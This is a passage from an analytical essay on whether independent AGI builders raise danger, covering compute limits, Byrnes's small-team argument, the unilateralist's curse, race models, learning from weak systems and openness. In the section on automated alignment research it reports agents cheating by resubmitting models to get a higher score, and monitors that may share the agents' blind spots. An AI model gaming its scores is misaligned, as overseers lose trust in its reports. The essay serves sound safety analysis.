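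He may also be able to make the model more capable by using techniques that developers apply after its main training, such as teaching it to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that one such technique usually improves a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times. If the leading companies increase their compute five-fold a year and their efficiency three-fold, their combined gain is 15-fold a year, so one very good technique could match about a year of progress. But he can't add the same technique twice, and the company that released the model has probably already used the well-known ones.

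A hobbyist who has a model's weights still lacks the company's training data, staff and computers. Small models run on ordinary machines. Willison wrote in November 2026 about running one with 27 billion parameters on his laptop. The largest models need much more memory, and the number of copies a hobbyist can run depends on how many chips he can pay for. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A hobbyist with eight chips couldn't run anywhere near that many with one of the largest models.

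Open-weight models raise more concern about misuse than about someone building AGI. A model doesn't have to match people at most intellectual tasks to help a criminal, and an agent could accidentally damage other people's systems if its owner gave it a careless instruction. But someone who downloads today's open-weight models has not built AGI and has no obvious way to turn them into it. How dangerous that person can become depends mostly on what companies publish. If a company released the weights of an AGI, people could run it without building anything themselves, and it would make more sense to object to the release than to the people who downloaded it.

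### A brain in a box in a basement

All the calculations so far assume that powerful AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computation. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that it won't. Byrnes expects a small group to build a superintelligence with little money and almost no warning, which Yudkowsky also expected years ago.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its surface. Even if that is wrong, the instructions for the brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. Humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah. He concludes that there must be a fairly simple learning method that produces general intelligence, and he believes today's language models don't have it. In his view, companies make up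 for this with huge amounts of data, chips and labour.

Byrnes guesses that someone who found the method could train a human-level system on roughly one gaming graphics card. He estimates this would take less than a thousandth of the compute companies used to train language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than the hobbyist gets from eight H100s in 90 days. If he is right, the 20,000-fold gap would not stop a hobbyist who found the method.

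Byrnes also thinks very little work separates the first impressive system of this kind from superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes millions of person-years. Language models become useful quickly by imitating what people have written, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but making it much better than any human takes little extra work. He expects the step to superintelligence to take two years at most, and it could happen within a single training run. He thinks the method is probably 5 to 25 years away but doesn't claim to know.

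Byrnes addresses the objection that someone would already have found such a profitable method. He answers that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a valuable idea can stay undiscovered for a long time, but they don't make it likely that a small group will find it.

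In a reply to the post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a better objection, that people usually build a bad version of a technology before a good one. The first brain-like systems might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, so they would first be useful to somebody with a huge data centre. Developers would also combine them with language models instead of starting again. Greenblatt therefore expects developers to be automating much of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He notes that programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and estimates that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best one.

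The point about Go doesn't help much if Byrnes is right about the starting point, because 300 gaming cards are still cheap. The point about bad early versions is much stronger. It assumes only that inventors don't find the most efficient form of a method at the first attempt, whether or not language models lead to AGI. Byrnes replies that something specific would have to hold progress back between the first impressive system and superintelligence, and that he can't see what it would be. Greenblatt answers that making the algorithm efficient would be slow work, which seems at least as plausible as finding the efficient form nearly all at once.

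In a later essay on language models, written partly to settle this, Byrnes argues that better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and one correction to how developers size their models. He takes this as weak evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best version of a method, but we can't tell from one family of models how the next will behave.

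Other readers disputed the argument from the brain. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that researchers have invented several alternatives to the Transformer that match it but don't clearly beat it, which suggests that scale, rather than a missing idea, accounts for most of the progress. Another saw no reason to expect a better method within ten years if language models fail, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its algorithm. Someone replied that researchers can only now afford to experiment at the right size. The computation a human brain does in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, costs about $200,000 and could cost about $30,000 in five years.

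The brain is good evidence that general intelligence can run on little computing power. Byrnes has much less evidence that a small group will find the method before a large company does, or that its first version will need so little computing power. Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s' worth of computing will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. That estimate covers all the small teams in the world combined. Even 3% is alarming, but nearly all of that risk must come from the few teams doing original research on learning algorithms, so it is no reason to worry about someone fine-tuning a chatbot.

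Byrnes doesn't think discouragement will achieve much. The researchers he worries about test new ideas on toy models and publish the results. He says they can agree with everything campaigners say against language models and still continue their own work. After the discovery, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence, and governments that monitor only large data centres would miss nearly all of them. His argument therefore supports premise 4 but makes it harder to defend premise 5, that discouragement lowers the total risk.

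### Knowledge and material

In 1964, Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested whether a small country could design an atomic bomb without access to secrets. It gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates (National Security Archive, 2025). A third later joined, and one of the original pair left. They could use only public sources, and had to communicate with their supervisors in writing so that facial expressions would not give anything away.

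The Nth Country Experiment took three years. Nobody built the bomb, but an experienced weapons designer told the physicists it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The same designer doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since the laboratory chose its staff strictly and these three were among the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also use the laboratory's computers and, unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

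Three clever people could do the physics, but a finished design left most of the work undone, and they couldn't have produced the plutonium themselves. The report on the experiment estimated that a country would have to spend about $60 million on a plant to produce it, and then about $10 million a year to run the plant with several hundred staff.

Training a large language model from scratch is similar. The basic method is public, and anyone can read Karpathy's code, but a hobbyist doesn't have enough chips. In Byrnes's scenario, by contrast, the hardware is already on sale in computer shops and only the knowledge is missing, so a single published paper could supply it. Even a rumour that someone had succeeded might help other groups, because they would know, as the physicists at Livermore did, that it could be done.

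Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a nuclear version of this. Suppose physicists had found that releasing the energy of the atom took only some glass, some metal and a battery, rather than plutonium or enriched uranium. Anyone could then have destroyed a city. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not have survived in anything like its present form, because a few people would have used the weapon. If one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be about 8,000 people today.

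Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, and none so far has been a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that this is luck, since nobody checked beforehand that nuclear weapons would be hard to make. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing individuals from doing harm and at cooperating with one another. He discusses extremely intrusive surveillance as one way to prevent individuals from doing harm, but recognises how badly a government could abuse it.

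The thought experiment shows that the risk depends heavily on how hard a dangerous technology is to make, but it gives no evidence that AGI is a black ball or that one person will be able to build it. If Byrnes's method exists, the danger would be worse in one respect than easy nuclear weapons, because people who mean well could build a misaligned system, and far more people hope to cure cancer than to destroy a city. Asking builders to hold back after the method was public would be nearly useless, because almost all of them would have to agree. Researchers would have to be cautious earlier, while the work still looked like toy models and nobody could be sure which of them mattered.

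## Does each additional independent builder raise the danger?

When several people could each build a dangerous system, one of them is enough. Suppose that fifteen programmers are each able to build a system that would do more harm than good, though none of them knows this. Each thinks the question over alone, reaches the right answer 75% of the time, and builds the system only if he believes it would benefit everybody. They all hold back only if all fifteen judge correctly, so the chance that somebody builds it is

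1 − 0.75¹⁵ ≈ 98.7%.

When each of several well-meaning people can take a step alone, the step is taken more often than it should be. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

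### Why good intentions don't help

Nobody in the example is greedy or reckless, but on average about four of the fifteen make a mistake, and the caution of the other eleven doesn't stop them. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The average opinion of a large group tends to be fairly accurate, but here the most optimistic person decides, and the most optimistic opinion gets further from the truth as the group grows.

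Each additional builder raises the danger, but the first few raise it far more than the rest. The chance that the harmful project goes ahead is 25% with one programmer, 44% with two, 76% with five and 94% with ten. A sixteenth programmer would add only a third of a percentage point, because one of the first fifteen would almost certainly have gone ahead anyway.

In the paper's model, each person estimates the project's value with some random error and proceeds if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and a typical error is 1, there is about an even chance that at least one of four people proceeds. A much worse project is easier to recognise. If the true value is −3, with the same typical error, the chance is only 2% with fifteen people, though it is 74% with a thousand. This is little comfort with AGI, because experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range so widely,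 from negligible to more likely than not, that some must contain very large errors.

The result assumes that one person can make the project happen alone and that everyone wants what is best for all. It also assumes that people's errors in judging the project's value are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, and that the project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out.

### The principle of conformity

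Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to follow it.

Builders can compare conclusions before they act. If the fifteen programmers follow the majority, the harmful project goes ahead only when at least eight are wrong, which happens 1.7% of the time. Connor Leahy, then a student, avoided the curse in roughly this way in 2019, when conversations with other people persuaded him not to release his own version of GPT-2. But talking takes time, and the builders may not know about one another. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as with some research on viruses.

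A builder can also correct his own estimate by asking what he should believe if he turns out to be the only one who likes the idea, much as a sensible bidder offers less than he thinks the item is worth. In one version of the paper's model, a person acting alone should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but if there are four people, each should go ahead only if his estimate is above 1, the size of a typical error.

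Finally, people can keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing laws and customs or hold a vote, and people who can't communicate might each imagine how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide, which Bostrom and colleagues also consider, would cut the chance that the harmful project goes ahead from 98.7% to 25%, because height is unrelated to optimism.

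A vote also requires deciding who may vote. Limiting it to people who can build AGI excludes those who decided long ago that it was too dangerous and never learned how. It also excludes nearly everyone the project would affect. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but don't settle it. It seems especially serious for AGI, since people who start AGI companies mostly do so because they think AGI is worth building.

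The curse works in reverse when people have vetoes. If any of the fifteen could block a good project, somebody would wrongly block it 98.7% of the time. OpenAI's new guidelines let any of several senior leaders stop a training run, so they will probably stop some runs that were safe. That is reasonable if letting a dangerous run continue might be irreversible.

### Builders who allow for the curse

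*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, points out that the 98.7% figure applies only to naive people. A rational builder who cares about everyone would notice that his choice matters only if nobody else builds the system. If the other fourteen all hold back, they probably think it harmful, and he has no reason to trust his judgement over theirs, so he should hold back too. But if everybody reasons like this, nobody goes ahead, and he can no longer infer anything about the project from the others' restraint, so he might as well trust his own judgement again.

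Each person can escape this circle by leaving the decision partly to chance. Suppose that good and harmful projects are equally common, and that wrongly going ahead is as bad as wrongly holding back. A person with an unfavourable impression of the project always holds back, while one with a favourable impression goes ahead with probability *x*.

If the project is good, each of the other fourteen has a 75% chance of a favourable impression, and so holds back with probability 1 − 0.75*x*. If the project is harmful, he holds back with probability 1 − 0.25*x*. The builder's own favourable impression makes the project three times as likely to be good as harmful, because 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. Once he supposes that the other fourteen have all held back, the odds become

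3 × [(1 − 0.75*x*) ÷ (1 − 0.25*x*)]¹⁴.

He is willing to leave the decision to chance only if these odds are even, so the expression must equal 1. The fourteenth root of 3 is about 1.0816, which gives

1 − 0.25*x* = 1.0816 × (1 − 0.75*x*),

and therefore *x* = 0.0816 ÷ 0.5612, or about 14.5%. The chance that at least one of the fifteen builds a harmful system is then

1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.1455)¹⁵ ≈ 42.6%.

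This is much better than 98.7% but still bad. The same fifteen people would also miss a good project 17.7% of the time. Overall, they would be wrong in about 30% of cases, which is worse than letting one person chosen arbitrarily (such as the tallest) decide and far worse than voting.

If builders are rational, adding more after the second hardly changes the danger. The chance that a harmful project goes ahead is 25% with one builder and 44% with two, and it approaches about 42.3% as the group grows. Each builder becomes more cautious as others join, which almost exactly offsets the increase in their number.

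The relative harm of the two mistakes matters much more. If wrongly going ahead is twice as bad as wrongly holding back, the chance for fifteen people falls to 19%. If it is at least three times as bad, nobody goes ahead, because someone who is right only 75% of the time shouldn't take that gamble even when he is alone. Most people would surely call a global catastrophe more than three times as bad as doing without AGI. A builder who goes ahead anyway either isn't reasoning in this way, believes he is right far more than 75% of the time, or thinks holding back is nearly as terrible, as Goertzel did when he talked about his grandmother.

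A reader asked whether the post was really an objection, since Bostrom and colleagues already include correcting one's estimate among their three remedies. The post's author largely agreed, but is more hopeful than Bostrom and colleagues, who doubt that real people can do the calculation.

Even people who can work out the best shared strategy have little reason to keep to it. Armstrong (2012) proves in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse* that if identical people who can't communicate all adopt the best strategy they can share, no one can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. When the strategy involves chance, departing from it alone doesn't make the outcome worse either. So one of the fifteen could act on every favourable impression without lowering the expected benefit, but if all fifteen did so, they would be back at 98.7%.

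Experiments suggest that people usually act too readily. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including AI researchers, doctors, judges and elected policymakers. *Unilateralist* (Baldava) recreates one of the games as a computer simulation. Each player receives a private hint about which of two boxes holds a reward, along with the chance that the hint is right. The group opens box A unless somebody insists on box B. In the experiments, people often imposed a choice that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. This offers some reassurance about a handful of large laboratories.

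Part of the explanation may be that people don't fully consider how others' actions depend on what those others know, as evidence cited in *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) suggests. The rational builder's argument depends on considering this. The LessWrong post cites a study of federal auctions in which companies bid impressively rationally, so a company may allow for the curse better than a hobbyist would. But companies can learn from overpaying in earlier auctions, and AGI builders would have no similar chance to practise.

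### Has acting alone mostly been good?

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often handle the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite possible side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. Markets also benefit from overconfident entrepreneurs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. He worries less about small companies than about giants like Google, because governments can more easily regulate a small company's product after its release. That is a good reason to leave most hobby projects alone, but it doesn't apply to a system whose harm can't be undone.

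Another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone with examples such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. It argues that societies already punish dissent in many ways, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. This is a fair warning against using the curse as a general objection to anything new.

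The examples don't help an AGI builder much, though. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent American missile attack as real, prevented a disaster by refusing to set something in motion. Tubman and Schindler risked their own lives and those of the people around them, but they couldn't have destroyed the world by being wrong. When many people take risks with limited losses, the successes can make up for the failures, but not when a single failure could kill everybody.

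Bostrom and colleagues concede that they aren't sure history would have gone better if everyone had followed their principle. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), calls it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

The draft offers two explanations for why unilateral action might have worked out well. People may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Or humanity may have been lucky in what amounted to one enormous bet on science. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but adopting it could make things worse if people are still too deferential. Excessive deference doesn't look like a serious problem in AI, where investors have given billions of dollars to people who go ahead despite warnings from famous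 colleagues.

### Real builders aren't interchangeable

The fifteen programmers are equally able to build the system, but real builders differ enormously, so we can't judge the danger from the number of builders without some idea of what each can do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the first superintelligence project would need so many resources that only states controlling the laboratories, data centres and chip factories could attempt it. Suppose that three such projects could succeed and that each has a 25% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 58%. A thousand hobbyists as unlikely to succeed as FinalState would add almost nothing to that. But if a simple method like the one Byrnes expects gave each hobbyist a one in a thousand chance of success, and 250 of them wrongly went ahead, the chance that at least one built something dangerous would be about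 22%.

AI researchers' errors are also related. They read the same papers and move between the same companies, so they may all make the same mistake. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make a majority vote, the best remedy, less reliable. If the programmers always agreed, the harmful project would go ahead 25% of the time whether there were fifteen of them or one, and a majority vote would fail just as often. If the fifteen agreed completely in half of cases and judged independently in the rest, somebody would go ahead 62% of the time and a vote would fail 13% of the time.

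Builders' errors can also be biased. Someone who has spent ten years on AGI, or whose company will go bankrupt without it, is more likely to underestimate the danger than to overestimate it. The model doesn't include this bias, so in this respect it is too optimistic about real builders.

Some builders also want money or fame. A builder who wants to be first has little reason to listen to fourteen others who know better, though he might be glad to if he cared about everyone. If he already knows the project is bad for other people, asking him to reflect on his own fallibility won't help much. He needs a self-interested reason to stop, such as a penalty. Self-interest can favour restraint, at least between governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest under certain conditions.

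The most problematic assumption is that it doesn't matter who acts, because a careful builder may displace a reckless one, as Shane Legg hoped in 2008. Suppose one company will build AGI with a 50% chance of catastrophe. A more careful group then starts building too, with a one in three chance of finishing first and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk falls to about 37%. But if the company responds by hurrying, and its own risk rises above 70%, the total risk will be higher than if the careful group had never joined.

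An additional group can also help without winning the race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the curse has a flipside, because if just one state finds out how to control advanced AI and shares the method, others are likely to adopt it. This is a reason to welcome independent safety research, but not work that only makes systems more capable.

### Racing to the precipice

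*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competitors affect one another's safety when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *μ* is high, skill affects who wins much more than reducing precautions does. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

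The simplest case is one where no team knows how skilled anybody is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is

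1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams mean more danger, because each has less chance of winning and therefore less to lose by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know only their own skill, and when they know everybody's. With *e* = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Skill matters little (*μ* = 1): 2 teams | Skill matters little (*μ* = 1): 5 teams | Skill matters a lot (*μ* = 5): 2 teams | Skill matters a lot (*μ* = 5): 5 teams |
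|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. Armstrong and colleagues think deliberately splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations, and they generally favour merging them.

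When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety depends only on how far ahead it is of the second team. A hobbyist in fiftieth place therefore has no effect, but a new company that nearly catches the leader can make the race much more dangerous, even if it never wins. This case matches the AI industry better than the other two because companies compare their models on public tests, although they can still hide their best work. The model assumes that every team builds, so it doesn't cover what happens when some teams decide that nobody should build.

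In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An independent builder trying to catch up with a large company starts far behind, so he may be especially tempted to skip precautions. But players in a simplified game have much less at stake than he does, and a builder with no hope of winning may not feel that he is in a race.

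*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during the period when AI is taking over AI research. Each gains from finishing early but bears only part of the added risk, and adding laboratories makes each one race harder. In the main scenario, they finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A shared limit on the fraction of computing power they spend on capabilities research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the comparison matters more than either figure.

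Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the same pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. But the model includes only laboratories, and the published findings would also reach every independent builder. If a single laboratory adopts the slower pace without a common rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls by much less.

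## What is lost if independent and early attempts are discouraged?

An extra builder may also do some good. People who support continued building argue that researchers learn things about safety from early systems that they can't learn from theory, and that having more builders prevents a few owners from controlling AGI. They also argue that disapproval stops only careful people, and that outsiders find faults that companies miss. Each argument has a serious reply, and the four arguments don't all support the same kind of building.

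### Learning from weak systems

In the 2010 essay that IEET reprinted, Goertzel not only disputed the danger but also wanted researchers to build early AGI systems such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and helpers for scientists. They would study how the systems thought and how ethically they behaved, and use what they saw to work towards a theory of AGI ethics. Humanity would then know far more than it did in 2010 when it decided what to do next, which might be to build a superhuman system, pause, or make an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

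OpenAI has a similar reason for releasing its products gradually. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one jump. Developers who expect a jump can prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, and OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 for that reason. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

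OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a good example of such learning. A few people inside the company were using a model trained to work for a long time on a single task, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored access for a limited group. It had not foreseen these failures well enough to test for them, which supports Goertzel's view that theory isn't enough. OpenAI also learned a lot from the attack on Hugging Face, but another company bore some of the harm.

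Researchers can also learn from much weaker models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents looked for ways to fix ten faults in small open-weight models. These faults included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past the model's refusals. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It could then read the other agents' results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

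Each method was scored on the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. If retraining raised a model's score on an honesty test from 40% to 85%, the method closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75% of the gap. For each fault, the agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. That mean falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. The agents could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

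Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The winning methods also worked on a test the agents did not know about, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents trained a model against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. In a separate trial, 12 agents spent a week on a 72-billion-parameter model and reduced all ten faults together.

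Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the humans tackled. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans had one try each and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150. The result still matters for independent researchers because the work was cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus chip rental.

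It's less clear how far such lessons carry over to more capable systems, since a model 4.7 times as large as a very small one is still small. Anthropic came closer to the real problem when it had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its safety training. After 60 hours the early version had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the two models score only 156 and 158 on a common index of ability, and the agents measured only the ten faults they were trying to fix.

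Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the best reply to the argument from learning in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They accept that most sciences correct their mistakes by trying again. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments and then relativity forced them to give up the idea, and nobody died because of the mistake. But a company that wrongly concludes that a very powerful system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error, and then there may be no second try.

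Bowkis and colleagues also expect the mistakes to be hard to see. Developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Several reassuring results may also share one flaw. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. The chance that all three pass it is one in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if they fail for the same reason. A company that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

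The Anthropic experiment doesn't answer this, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that public tests can measure. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed whatever the agents were inclined to overlook.

Learning from early systems also speeds up the arrival of dangerous ones. Capabilities researchers learn more from each new model than safety researchers do, because they can measure success quickly. Chen and colleagues share this worry. Some faults may appear only when a system works alone for days, so each attempt to fix them will take far longer than half an hour. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that OpenAI's plan for surviving superintelligence depends on unproven assumptions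 that OpenAI should have to prove. OpenAI itself acknowledged, in its statement on planning for AGI, that the balance between the benefits and dangers of release could shift, and that it would then change its plans significantly.

The evidence supports Goertzel's view of weak systems, which have taught researchers things that nobody worked out in advance. It supports the companies much less, because they have adopted only half of his plan. He wanted people to stop after the early systems and decide together whether to continue, but the companies study each model while already training the next.

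### Who would own AGI?

OpenAI began as an attempt by outsiders to prevent a monopoly. OpenAI (2015) announced a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges that would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. The announcement on its website calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The version quoted the next day in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) is more cautious, ending "as is possible safely".

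Altman and Musk, then OpenAI's co-chairs, explained their thinking to the journalist Steven Levy. Altman said that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and he expected many AI systems to stop the occasional criminal who had one in the same way. He was more afraid of a single system vastly more powerful than any other, because nothing could oppose it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

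The blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) imagines that the rich and powerful of the 1920s foresee the atomic bomb and fear that the first country to build one will rule the world. To prevent this, they pay physicists to invent a bomb that needs only parts from a Model T engine and no uranium, and they send instructions to every household. A small mistake in assembling the bomb destroys half the planet. The plan prevents a monopoly, but everyone is dead within a week.

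Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons needs at least one person who wants to destroy a city. Alexander's earlier story needs only a careless person, so it is a closer parallel for misalignment. He describes a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and all work for Dr. Good. But if she publishes everything she discovers, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on while she is still testing. Alexander concludes that openness allows "the most careless person in the world" to set the pace.

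He says this depends on two assumptions, a hard takeoff and an AI that is difficult to control. If AI improves slowly and people can correct it as they go, he thinks OpenAI's approach makes the most sense. If it improves very quickly, giving everyone an AI achieves little, because there is hardly any time between the first useful system and one that nobody controls. Testing weak systems also helps little in that case, because even if researchers might establish that an AI as clever as a cow behaves well, a superhuman one would have many options that the weaker system lacked.

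Alexander is less convincing about power. He points out that governments can break up monopolies, and that even if Google took over the world, this would matter little compared with extinction. But if a government owns the AGI, nobody is left to break up the monopoly. Weighing these risks also requires estimating how likely each outcome is. Suppose openness reduced the chance of a permanent dictatorship by ten percentage points and raised the chance of extinction by one. Anyone who thought such a dictatorship more than a tenth as bad as extinction should favour openness.

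People at OpenAI took the essay seriously. In emails from January 2016 that Internal Tech Emails published, written about three weeks after OpenAI's public launch, Hassabis directed Musk to the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised its argument about the risk of a hard takeoff and wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He added that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", as Fortune (2024) reported.

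Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if every developer has the same algorithms, the leaders will be closer together. If a system needs six months of safety work after it first runs, a developer two years ahead can do that work and still finish first, but one two months ahead has to skip it or lose the lead. The same goes for a safeguard that makes the system run a hundred times more slowly.

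Bostrom accepts that closer competition makes it harder for one developer to keep all the benefits, but openness could also help a tiny group win. If every group had to make every discovery itself, five people would have almost no chance against a large company. If all the discoveries but one are public, each group's chance is roughly proportional to its size. With 10,000 people looking for the last idea, a group of five would have about a one in 2,000 chance of finding it first, and 500 such groups would together have about a one in four chance. If one of those groups found it first, and the idea were enough to produce a superintelligence on ordinary computers, openness would have given five people control over the future.

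Bostrom also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Competition among humans did not protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet. Systems built from the same published code might also share a flaw that makes them all fail together. He thinks developers should be open about their safety methods and goals, but he is much more doubtful about publishing science and code when advanced AI is near. If a developer published early and stopped later, as Sutskever suggested, outsiders would have no reason to rely on its promise to share AGI, which would defeat much of the purpose of openness.

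In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a split among safety researchers over this and thought that fear of concentrated power was justified. Among the defenders of open models, Zuckerberg wants everyone to have superintelligence, and LeCun argues that private AI systems will soon control what everyone reads and watches. He calls that danger "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe caused by the misuse" of open systems, in a passage quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He may be right about misuse, but the comparison leaves out misalignment, which worried Alexander.

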